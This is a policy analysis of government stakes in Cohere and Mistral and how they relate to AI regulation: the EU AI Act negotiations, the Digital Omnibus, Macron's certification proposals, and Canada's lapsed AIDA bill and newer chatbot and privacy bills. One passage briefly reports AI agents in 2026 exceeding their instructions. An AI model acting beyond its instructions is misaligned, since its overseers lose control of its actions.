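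Investors in private technology companies usually negotiate additional rights. They may get regular financial reports or the right to buy more shares later, and the holders of a new class of shares may be able to veto a sale of the company. If the round raises C$7 billion, Canada will hold about 23 per cent of the new shares, so the other new investors could outvote it even within that class.

Solomon went further on the day of the announcement, saying the investment gave Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". He has not explained what that seat involves, which could be anything from a vote on the board to regular conversations with management. The government has not announced any special powers of control. Carney described the investment as a commercial one alongside private investors, which suggests that Canada's shares carry much the same rights as theirs.

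Canada probably gets more influence from the payments it has yet to make than from its votes. After the last payment, it will have only its shares and whatever penalties the contract contains. The government has not published the payment schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how long this influence will last.

### The secrecy and the criticism

Solomon told BetaKit that the undisclosed terms were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would weaken the government's position in negotiating other investments. He added that the Canada Development Investment Corporation carries out due diligence before it invests.

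This is a reasonable argument for keeping the share price and revenue targets secret, but a much weaker one for hiding safety terms. If other companies learned that Cohere had to let the institute test its models, they might expect the same condition. This matters beyond Cohere because the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, has called the deal "a poster child" for the stakes he wants Canada to take, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*.

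*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that the opposition Conservatives asked the government to publish the terms and explain why it needed to invest at all. *Carney’s $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*, from Juno News, an outlet hostile to the government, covered a speech in the House of Commons by the Conservative MP David Bexte. Bexte asked why taxpayers should fund a company that wealthy investors already wanted to fund. He also pointed out that Dominic Barton, whom Carney had chosen to chair the agency Invest in Canada, was a partner at Radical Ventures, Cohere's first investor. This connection does not show that Barton influenced the deal.

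Bexte's first point matters for safety as well as for taxpayers, because Cohere could refuse any condition it disliked if other investors would readily replace Canada's money. However, Cohere had not secured all of the C$7 billion by 29 October, though it had most of it, and finding another C$1.6 billion would have taken some effort. Canada probably had enough bargaining power to obtain a modest safety condition, such as a few weeks of testing before each major release.

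Others doubted the strategy. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, argued that the deal undermined the case for strategic public investment. *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Riehl, 2026) reports that policy analysts asked whether the government should be picking winners and betting so much on one company. Venture capitalists asked what milestones Cohere had to meet and what control the government had gained. Solomon's claim of control needs better evidence if professional investors cannot tell what control the government has.

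Sean Mullin, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School, defended the investment because he thought it risky to run critical infrastructure on AI models that Canada could not control, though he did not expect Cohere to replace the American companies. This is a good argument for sovereignty, but it is not about safety.

Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada objected that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies" (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). This is the objection most relevant to safety, because a minister in that position would have to weigh a warning about Cohere's product against the value of the state's shares.

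### Aleph Alpha and a second sponsor

In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would take over the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Ottawa and Berlin supported the deal, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). The combined company was worth about US$20 billion and would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*. Reports differ on whether the merger is complete. HeadTopics dates the merger to September, while BetaKit described it as "in the final stages" at the end of October.

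The merger makes Cohere's promise to Canada look less demanding, because the company can keep its Canadian headquarters and still run a second one in Berlin. It could later move some of its safety researchers to Germany without breaking any of the five published commitments, as long as it created the promised jobs in Canada.

It also strengthened the position of the Schwarz Group, Cohere's lead investor, which was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. Schwarz runs a cloud service, STACKIT, and has said it wants to base Cohere's models there. Lead investors usually negotiate the terms of a round, so Schwarz may well have more influence over Cohere than Canada does. It could insist on security tests before hosting a model. But it also needs customers for its data centres, and tests that delayed a model would delay that business.

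Cohere has not named the German government among its investors. The government's influence comes from its support for the merger and from Cohere's interest in selling to German public bodies. In February 2026, Canada and Germany announced they would set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance to strengthen their AI capacity and reduce their dependence on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Canada's AI strategy describes the alliance as a way to attract investment, promote Canadian talent and open markets for Canadian firms.

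Canada and Germany could have more influence over Cohere together than either has alone. Both governments want to use Cohere's models for sensitive work, so both would benefit from finding weaknesses early. Cohere presents itself as a supplier that governments can trust, so it would struggle to justify refusing a joint request for testing. The two governments have also said they want to develop AI that serves people, in response to growing worries about the most advanced models.

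So far, Canada and Germany have better reasons to compete than to cooperate. Canada wants Cohere to build data centres in Canada, while Schwarz wants to run Cohere's models in Germany. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, has said the company is open to hosting in Europe, particularly for customers outside Canada. If Ottawa withheld an instalment because Cohere had refused a safety test, Cohere could ask Schwarz for the money and offer to expand in Germany. Berlin might welcome the investment without learning about the dispute. Unless the two governments agree in advance to support each other's safety demands, a second sponsor probably makes it easier for Cohere to refuse those demands.

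## Did France weaken the EU AI Act to protect Mistral?

France helped weaken the Act, and Mistral was one reason. In November 2023, after months of lobbying by Mistral, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for developers of AI models with codes of conduct. They failed, but the final law required much less of a developer of Mistral's size than the European Parliament had wanted. American companies had also pressed for similar changes, and Microsoft and OpenAI had started before Mistral existed, so France's share of the responsibility is uncertain. More recently, France has sought to delay parts of the Act, but it has also called for new checks on AI models that would probably apply to some of Mistral's products.

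### Parliament's text and Mistral's objections

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. Software that screened job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. Large language models did not fit this scheme well because the same model could do both jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that in late 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, EU governments proposed extending some of the strict requirements to general-purpose systems but left the difficult decisions to the Commission. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so its conclusions are partisan, but it drew on documents it obtained through freedom of information requests.

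Parliament wanted to put the rules in the law itself. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have had to disclose that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have applied to the companies that built foundation models, not to those that used them, according to the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

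Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a Mistral model, and customers discover that it will help them write convincing fraud letters. Under Parliament's text, Mistral would have had to look for such weaknesses before releasing the model. If the law had covered only applications, the bank would have had to look for them, although it had not trained the model and knew less about it.

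Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. In October 2023 he compared his models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He therefore thought that application developers should make their products safe. A month later he argued that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a statement quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2023). Mistral also complained that the Act was becoming a bureaucracy that would put European start-ups at a disadvantage, and called for a product safety law instead, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI rules* (2023).

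The comparison with a programming language is weak because a model, unlike a language, may answer a request for malware, and its developer can train it to refuse. Mistral's worry about costs was more reasonable, since it had about 20 employees in 2023. But a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that complying with safety rules would add only about 1 per cent to the development cost of models smaller than GPT-4, and concluded that Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha could and should pay this. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the rules would hardly have made European models impossible. The analysis did not, however, estimate the cost of any delay to a release.

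### Cédric O and the access to Macron

Cédric O, a former digital minister who was Mistral's adviser and main lobbyist, made the company's case most forcefully. In 2022, while still in office, he told a conference in New York that he wanted more regulation of AI, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. By 2023 he was writing that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

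ChatGPT appeared between these statements and changed many people's views of AI. O had also acquired shares in Mistral, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) cited reports that they had earned him €23 million. The group added that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It did not explain how he could hold the shares despite the ownership ban or how long that ban lasted, so its account does not establish that he broke the rules.

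Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist French senator, told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position in an attempt to weaken the Act, according to PYMNTS. Some European lawmakers also accused O of a conflict of interest. A person from the private sector who followed Mistral's early days told Herrero that O had drawn the criticism, which gave Mensch time to grow into his job, 24 Chasa reported.

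Mistral had direct access to officials too. In June 2023, on stage at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, Mensch asked President Emmanuel Macron how France would ensure that regulation did not hold back innovation. Just over two months after Mistral's founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department. That summer the company opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe.

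Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had said something one week and seen an announcement based on it from the top of the state the next. He did not say that this concerned the AI Act. His account shows how quickly a founder's idea could reach French policy, but it does not establish that Mistral dictated the government's position in Brussels.

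### The paper of November 2023

By October 2023 negotiators from Parliament, the Commission and the member states had moved towards a compromise with different tiers of duties. The strictest tier would cover "very capable foundation models", whose developers might need a strategy for reducing risks and regular checks by independent auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

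France, Germany and Italy then reversed course, which Agence Europe called a U-turn. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* said they had retreated from a tiered approach that negotiators had already agreed. According to Brussels Signal (2023), the three governments pressed Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, to change direction, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest.

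Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in an informal joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the risks lay in how AI was applied, not in the technology itself. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities and limits. In line with developers' existing practice, the card might list the number of parameters, the intended uses and the results of tests for bias and security.

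A new AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and a study of their likely effects.

The paper's proposal would have changed little about how developers handled safety. A company that had tested its model badly could still have released it, as long as it published a model card. The suggested contents of the card came from existing practice, so careful developers were already doing most of what the paper required. Later that month, AI experts warned the German government that the Act would be a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

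An earlier plan would have made the code of conduct binding only on major providers, most of them American. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less, according to The Decoder. They wanted the same rules to apply to everyone, including Mistral, which suggests that the paper wasn't designed only to spare the company. But the rules they proposed were so light that they would have placed little burden on Mistral.

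Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner for the internal market, criticised Mistral in the last weeks of the negotiations. According to 24 Chasa, he said that it was normal for the company to lobby, but that it was defending its own business, not the public interest. Mistral's influence in Paris therefore did not extend to every powerful French official in Brussels.

Negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the effort had been worth it, according to Fortune (2023). Neither technology lobbyists nor digital rights groups were satisfied. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, which American technology companies help fund, thought lawmakers should have waited until they understood AI better.

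### What changed between Parliament's text and the law

The three texts differed most on which developers had to test their models and on what would happen if they didn't.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All developers of foundation models | All developers, with no separate tier | All developers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk |
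| Legal form | Binding duties | Codes of conduct with a compulsory model card | Binding duties; a voluntary code can help to show compliance |
| Risk testing | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, for example with help from independent experts | Report test results on the model card | Compulsory only for models with systemic risk; developers can do the tests themselves |
| Documentation | Technical documents, instructions for businesses using the model and an entry in an EU database | Model card | Technical documents and information for businesses using the model |
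| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material used in generative models | No requirement | Copyright policy and a summary of all training content |
| Open models | Same duties as closed models | Same model card as closed models | No documentation duties under a free licence, unless the model carries systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, which the Commission imposes |

Mistral lost the main argument, because the Act regulates models and Mistral had wanted it to regulate only applications. The company also has to publish a summary of its training data, although Mensch had said that the Act should not force him to reveal business secrets. This requirement goes further than Parliament's text, because the summary covers more than copyrighted material.

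The systemic-risk threshold helped Mistral much more. In early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model that met it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral therefore avoided having to test its models for dangerous behaviour and reduce the risks, duties that Parliament would have applied to every developer. But the threshold is a fixed number of computing operations, so it protects Mistral less as the company trains larger models.

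The exemption for open models also suited Mistral, which had published the weights of its first model in 2023, as well as Meta and other open developers. It probably mattered less for safety than the threshold, because it spares open developers some paperwork, while the threshold determines who has to test for dangerous abilities.

Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called the current version "fine". Once the law was settled, the two companies no longer presented it as a threat to their existence, but these statements do not show that their lobbying produced the result.

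### Would the law have looked the same without Mistral?

The best available comparison is between the compromise of October 2023 and the deal that December. The strictest tier shrank from about ten companies to one model, and the deal dropped compulsory independent audits. The two counts use different definitions, so comparing them exaggerates the change. Still, the rules became weaker after France, Germany and Italy intervened.

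American companies wanted weaker rules too. In March 2023, a month before Mistral was founded, Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI had already argued for this in 2022, shortly before it launched ChatGPT. Microsoft later asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The French government could therefore have heard all of Mistral's main arguments without speaking to Mensch.

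Microsoft's proposal was also closer than France's to the Act's final structure. In a position paper of 13 October 2023, the company proposed focusing the rules on the most capable models. The Act does this with its threshold, while the three governments had said in writing that they opposed two tiers. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Even so, the governments' position probably affected the final bargain. Parliament wanted duties for every developer and the three largest EU countries wanted almost none, so a law that applied its strictest duties to very few models was an obvious compromise.

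Germany also helped to weaken the law, partly for the benefit of its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, and its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat. Lobbying papers show that the company also wanted rules for applications and not for models. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, supported the same policy, saying that Germany had to regulate applications if it wanted to play "in the top AI league worldwide", according to DailyAI. Aleph Alpha later stopped competing with large general models and agreed to merge with Canada's Cohere.

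A source close to the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly supported the French position, which suggests that France moved first. Italy, which had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, also signed the paper, so a government could want lighter rules without a national champion.

France also had wider industrial aims. The three governments wrote that they wanted "European players" to emerge, and O's open letter had support from well beyond the AI industry, including from the chair of Airbus. In 2026, Roland Lescure, the economy minister, argued that Europe would be "fichus" (done for) if its AI industry amounted only to Mistral, according to KultureGeek's *Le ministre de l'Économie refuse que l'IA européenne repose uniquement sur Mistral*. His remark is weak evidence of what the government wanted three years earlier.

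France would probably have resisted strict rules even without Mistral. But Mistral probably made France push harder, because French officials could point to a promising company in Paris that the rules might harm, and the company had a former minister to make the argument. Nobody can say how many of the final changes resulted from this added pressure.

France's acceptance of the final law is important evidence against the claim that it weakened the Act to protect Mistral. Blocking the law would have required at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together easily met the population requirement and needed only one more country. They may have doubted that they could find one, or feared being blamed for wrecking the Act. All three voted for the law, which imposed binding duties on model developers and allowed the Commission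 to fine them, including Mistral.

### The partnership with Microsoft

In February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and agreed to provide servers for training and distributing Mistral's models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the Act.

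The announcement angered some legislators, because Mistral and its supporters had said that lighter rules would help Europe become independent of American technology. Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its own lobbying. They thought this might have broken rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

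The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations saw the large American companies lobby less towards the end. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies had less need to because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

A simpler explanation for the partnership is that Mistral needed computing power it could not afford to build, and Microsoft had plenty. Microsoft's investment was only a seventh of the €105 million Mistral had raised in its first funding round, so it bought little control. The companies could also want the same lighter rules without coordinating, so the overlap in timing does not prove that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

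Mistral's talks with Microsoft do weaken the claim that France was protecting European independence. If French officials knew about the talks, they were arguing for sovereignty on behalf of a company that was about to rely more on an American one. If they did not know, Mistral had not told them something that mattered to their argument. The relationship has since grown, and by September 2026 Mistral had a commercial agreement with Microsoft worth several billion dollars, according to KultureGeek.

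### The request for a pause and the Digital Omnibus

In March 2025 Mensch called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but said it was "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market and companies' slow adoption of AI (Bertuzzi, 2025). In July, however, Mistral joined more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in an open letter asking the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The pause would have covered the duties on high-risk uses of AI and those on general-purpose models, which were due to start within weeks.

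The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models start on time, and Mistral signed the voluntary Code of Practice that month. Mistral had asked for a delay but prepared to comply without one, so its position was less hostile than the letter alone suggests.

France also wanted a delay, though a narrower one. In November 2025 France and Germany jointly called for postponing the high-risk rules by a year. A week later Macron asked for a European strategy built on simpler regulation, large investments in technology and more protection from American and Chinese companies, according to News' *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe* (2025). In the same speech he praised Mistral and two other French companies, the medical booking service Doctolib and the insurer Alan.

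The Commission's proposal, the Digital Omnibus, became law in July 2026. It delayed the duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that assesses job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. Companies that build those applications gained the most time.

The Omnibus gave Mistral much less than the letter had asked for, because its duties as a model developer stayed in force. Mistral may still gain indirectly, since customers with more time to comply may buy AI sooner, but so may every other AI supplier, including OpenAI. It would be hard to argue that France sought the delay mainly for Mistral's sake, especially as many European manufacturers wanted it too. American pressure is another possible cause of the delay. According to Meyer (2025), lawmakers who had helped to write the Act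 feared by March 2025 that the EU would weaken it because of lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

### Mistral's charge against its rivals

In 2026 some American developers began to call for stricter regulation. In June Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused them of a "marketing of fear" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

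Mistral repeated the charge on 15 September, the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they were working to create a body to oversee AI risks. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that Mistral told the news agency AFP some companies were using the period "to strengthen their market position". Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) gave a fuller version, in which Mistral said these companies were promoting regulations written to favour themselves over their competitors.

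Mistral acknowledged that careless use of AI agents had already had serious consequences that year, and it recommended suitable computing infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights. A month later Mensch told France Inter radio that the main risk was that two or three companies would control the technology, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). He doubted warnings that people could lose control of AI. He attributed recent cases of agents exceeding their instructions to poor design and supervision, and said operators could still switch the systems off.

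These remarks are close to what he said in 2023, when he wanted application developers to take responsibility for safety. Mistral's recommendations in 2026 were still mostly about how customers install and supervise AI, and they did not include outside tests of a model before its release.

His suspicion of his rivals is reasonable, since large companies can usually comply with complicated rules more easily than small ones. But Google and Microsoft lobbied for lighter rules in 2023, so large developers do not always see strict regulation as an advantage. Mistral also has a commercial interest in weaker rules. A rule such as compulsory testing above a computing threshold has the same effect on safety whatever its supporters hope to gain, and the threshold can spare small companies the cost.

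Macron has adopted only part of Mensch's argument. During a visit by Pope Leo XIV in September 2026, he called for an international organisation to prevent a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models, according to Таралеж's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*. But in November he said that people had good reason to worry about losing control of AI, a danger that Mensch had played down on the radio a month earlier. Macron contradicted Mistral on this point, so the French government does not simply repeat the company's positions.

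### Would Macron's proposed certification bind Mistral?

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. Ten companies, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, publish the systems' known risks and install ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

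Mistral thus accepted in principle something close to the independent evaluation that Parliament had written into Article 28b. But the commitment was voluntary, and the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Macron also proposed stronger checks. He told the newspaper Les Echos that companies would accept audits and certification of models "before putting them in the hands of children", according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was describing a charter that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sign. Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* pointed out that joining was voluntary.

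A few days later he returned to the subject in a video, but reports differ on which AI products he meant. Focus' *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки* quotes him as saying that AI should undergo audits and prior certification, roughly as toys do, and mentions no limit to products for children. ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026) says he was talking about models intended for children and adolescents. The second reading is more likely because it matches both the Les Echos interview and the comparison with toys.

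Macron's statements, taken together, imply that a European rule would cover Mistral in the same way as its competitors, though he neither said that the checks would apply to Mistral nor exempted it. He told Les Echos that France would promote a European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. He also described the effort as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and in the video he called Mistral one of the few companies in the world that build such models.

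A rule about children would probably affect Mistral's consumer chatbot, which it launched as Le Chat in 2024, but might not affect the models it sells to banks and armed forces. Open models would be harder to regulate, since anyone can download one and build a children's toy around it. Macron has not said whether Mistral or the toy maker would then need the certificate. A system modelled on toy certification could also be weak, because European manufacturers can certify many toys themselves if they follow recognised standards.

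France could not easily impose such a rule alone. According to Clubic, it would have to notify the Commission of a national law on online services before adopting it. The clearest test will come when EU governments negotiate a legal text, because France must then decide whether to support compulsory outside audits and whether to ask for exceptions that suit Mistral.

Macron has continued to promote Mistral. In the same video, he proposed mobilising about €50 billion over five years and reaching one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, partly to keep the company at the frontier. He presented the investment and the audits as separate plans. Making the money conditional on passing an audit would give the government a strong way to enforce its safety policy.

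France has been much less specific about liability, or who pays when AI causes harm. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised to clarify responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Macron wrote that he wanted to "responsabiliser" developers, which NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates as holding them accountable. The verb can also mean encouraging people to behave responsibly, without making them pay for damage. It is therefore unclear from his statement whether the bank in the earlier example could recover its losses from Mistral.

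## Has backing Cohere changed Canada's plans to regulate AI?

Backing Cohere has probably not changed Canada's plans to regulate AI by much. Canada's broad AI bill was still before Parliament when the government promised Cohere its first C$240 million, and it died in January 2025 because the session ended. Since then, ministers have proposed narrower laws on chatbots and personal data, which would probably not affect most of Cohere's products. The narrower approach fits a general policy of using AI for economic growth better than an effort to protect one company, although Cohere is so central to that policy that the two are hard to separate.

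### What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The original text covered "high-impact" systems but did not define them. In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent a House of Commons committee a set of amendments from his department (ISED, 2023). They listed seven high-impact uses, including hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots built on large language models.

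Before making a general-purpose system available for the first time, a company would have had to

- assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause;
- take steps to reduce the risks, and test whether those steps worked;
- build in features that let people oversee the system;
- describe its abilities, limits and risks in plain language;
- do its best to make AI-generated output recognisable;
- have a qualified outsider assess whether it had met these requirements.

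Companies that operated such systems would have had to keep checking for risks and report serious incidents. An AI and Data Commissioner could have entered their premises and tested their systems.

To sell a new model under these rules, Cohere would have had to look for dangerous uses and hire an outsider to check its work. The outsider would have assessed Cohere's compliance but might not have tested the model independently unless later regulations required it. The duties would have applied only once a system reached the market, so Cohere would not have had to show compliance during research and development.

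AIDA would still have been stricter on Cohere than the EU's AI Act is. The Canadian amendments required an outside assessment of every general-purpose system, whatever its size, while the EU requires safety tests only for models with systemic risk.

Critics had warned that AIDA would give the industry department a conflict of interest, because it would both promote the AI industry and police it. Champagne responded by proposing more investigative power for the commissioner, but the commissioner would have stayed inside the department, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix problems. The same department later gave Cohere the C$240 million, so if AIDA had passed, the minister funding Cohere would also have decided whether to issue orders against it.

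### Why the bill died

Champagne told the committee that without the law, AI systems would remain "unregulated in Canada for many more years". The committee had received C-27 in April 2023, according to the law firm Fasken (2023), and had to study a new privacy law along with the AI rules. Groups as different as the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted more consultation. Some of Canada's leading AI start-ups and some large companies that used AI also objected, as Hemmadi reported in *Businesses warn Ottawa’s proposal for AI rules are too vague*.

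The bill had still not passed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, along with any government bill that has not become law. The criticism may have delayed the bill long enough for prorogation to end it, but Cohere was only one of many sources of that criticism.

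### What Cohere asked for

In September 2023 the government launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, as a stopgap until AIDA could take effect. Cohere signed it that month. By December 2025 the code had 46 signatories, according to ISED's briefing notes for the AI minister, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025).

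In its 1 March 2024 letter to the Commons committee, *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA*, Cohere supported having an AI law but wanted to narrow most of the duties that would have applied to it.

| Government's proposal | Cohere's request |
|---|---|
| The developer assesses and reduces the risks of foreseeable uses | The business that deploys the system does this, with "appropriate support" from the developer |
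| An outsider assesses compliance for every general-purpose system | Only for systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| The developer tries to make AI output recognisable | The business that deploys the system does this |
| Existing systems have to comply after a grace period | Only if the company significantly modifies them after the law takes effect |

Cohere argued that a developer often cannot know how its customers will use a model. This is a good argument about some risks. For example, a bank that uses a Cohere model to assess loan applications is better placed than Cohere to check whether the model treats applicants fairly.

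This argument is weaker when applied to dangerous abilities that a model acquires in training, such as writing malware, because the developer is usually best placed to find them. Cohere cited three studies to show that fixing problems in a model does not reliably make the applications built on it safer. All three were about bias, so they provide little evidence on whether developers should test for hacking skills.

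Cohere's position was similar to Mistral's but more moderate. Mistral wanted the EU to regulate only applications, while Cohere accepted rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Cohere also asked Canada to align its law with those of the EU and other trading partners. Alignment with the EU would probably have suited Cohere, since very few models met the EU's systemic-risk threshold in early 2024.

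Cohere also had a reasonable worry about cost. Outside assessments are expensive, few experts can do them, and a fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear than for Google. The government could have paid for the assessments or phased them in, but Cohere's proposal would have exempted many systems altogether.

### Cohere's lobbying since the first investment

Cohere's federal lobbying registration began on 6 December 2024, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation's *Active Lobbying Registration* (2024). The government announced the C$240 million that same month. The Foundation also reported that Cohere later registered to lobby nine federal bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office, about Canada's leadership on AI at the G7 summit.

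*Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (Hemmadi, 2025) says that by mid-September 2025 Cohere had reported 45 contacts with federal officials that year, 14 of them about government purchasing. Cohere had also recently lobbied the branch of the industry department that drafts laws such as AIDA.

The pace of lobbying then more than doubled. Lobbied Canada's *Cohere*, an unofficial copy of registry data from August 2026, counts 144 contacts in a year. The subjects include digital legislation, purchasing, relations with the United States and AIDA. Cohere also listed offering its expertise to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which could help the institute's researchers but could also let the company influence how they test models.

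These records show that Cohere had regular access to the people who write AI policy, but not what it asked for in those meetings or whether officials agreed. Much of the contact was about selling software, which Cohere would have wanted to do regardless of how the government planned to regulate AI.

### What the government has proposed instead

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. In a speech a month later, he said he would focus more on the economic benefits of AI than on regulating its risks, the Investigative Journalism Foundation reported. Cohere and Google's Canadian arm were among five organisations that reported meeting him in his first month. That June, Solomon told The Logic that Canada should be "unapologetic about championing our champions", and named Cohere as one of them.

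By September 2025, he had said that the government would not bring back AIDA in full but was working on an updated framework. His December briefing notes described protecting data and privacy as "a key regulatory focus" and listed helping Canadian AI champions grow among the government's aims.

The national AI strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, followed this plan. Mark Carney promised laws on privacy, online safety and children's data, and a larger AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*). He did not mention general safety duties for companies that develop models in his speech. In *Canada’s AI Gamble* (2026), the law firm MLT Aikins criticized the strategy's lack of enforceable rules and expected any legislation to be less strict at first than the EU's.

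Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Solomon on 15 June whether he would introduce a bill like AIDA. Solomon replied with the strategy's targets for jobs and AI use, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). When Ste-Marie pressed him about oversight, Solomon cited two bills that the government had just introduced. He later mentioned the voluntary code but never said that AIDA's duties for developers would return.

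One of the two bills, C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee social media, AI chatbots and some other online services. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to immediate human help, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, as the lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) explains.

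The other bill, C-36, is about personal data. It would let people demand the deletion of deepfakes, and it would make companies be more open about automated decisions, such as those on mortgages and jobs. Solomon said the bill's duty to protect children's information would also apply to AI companies, so it would presumably bind Cohere when the company handles such data.

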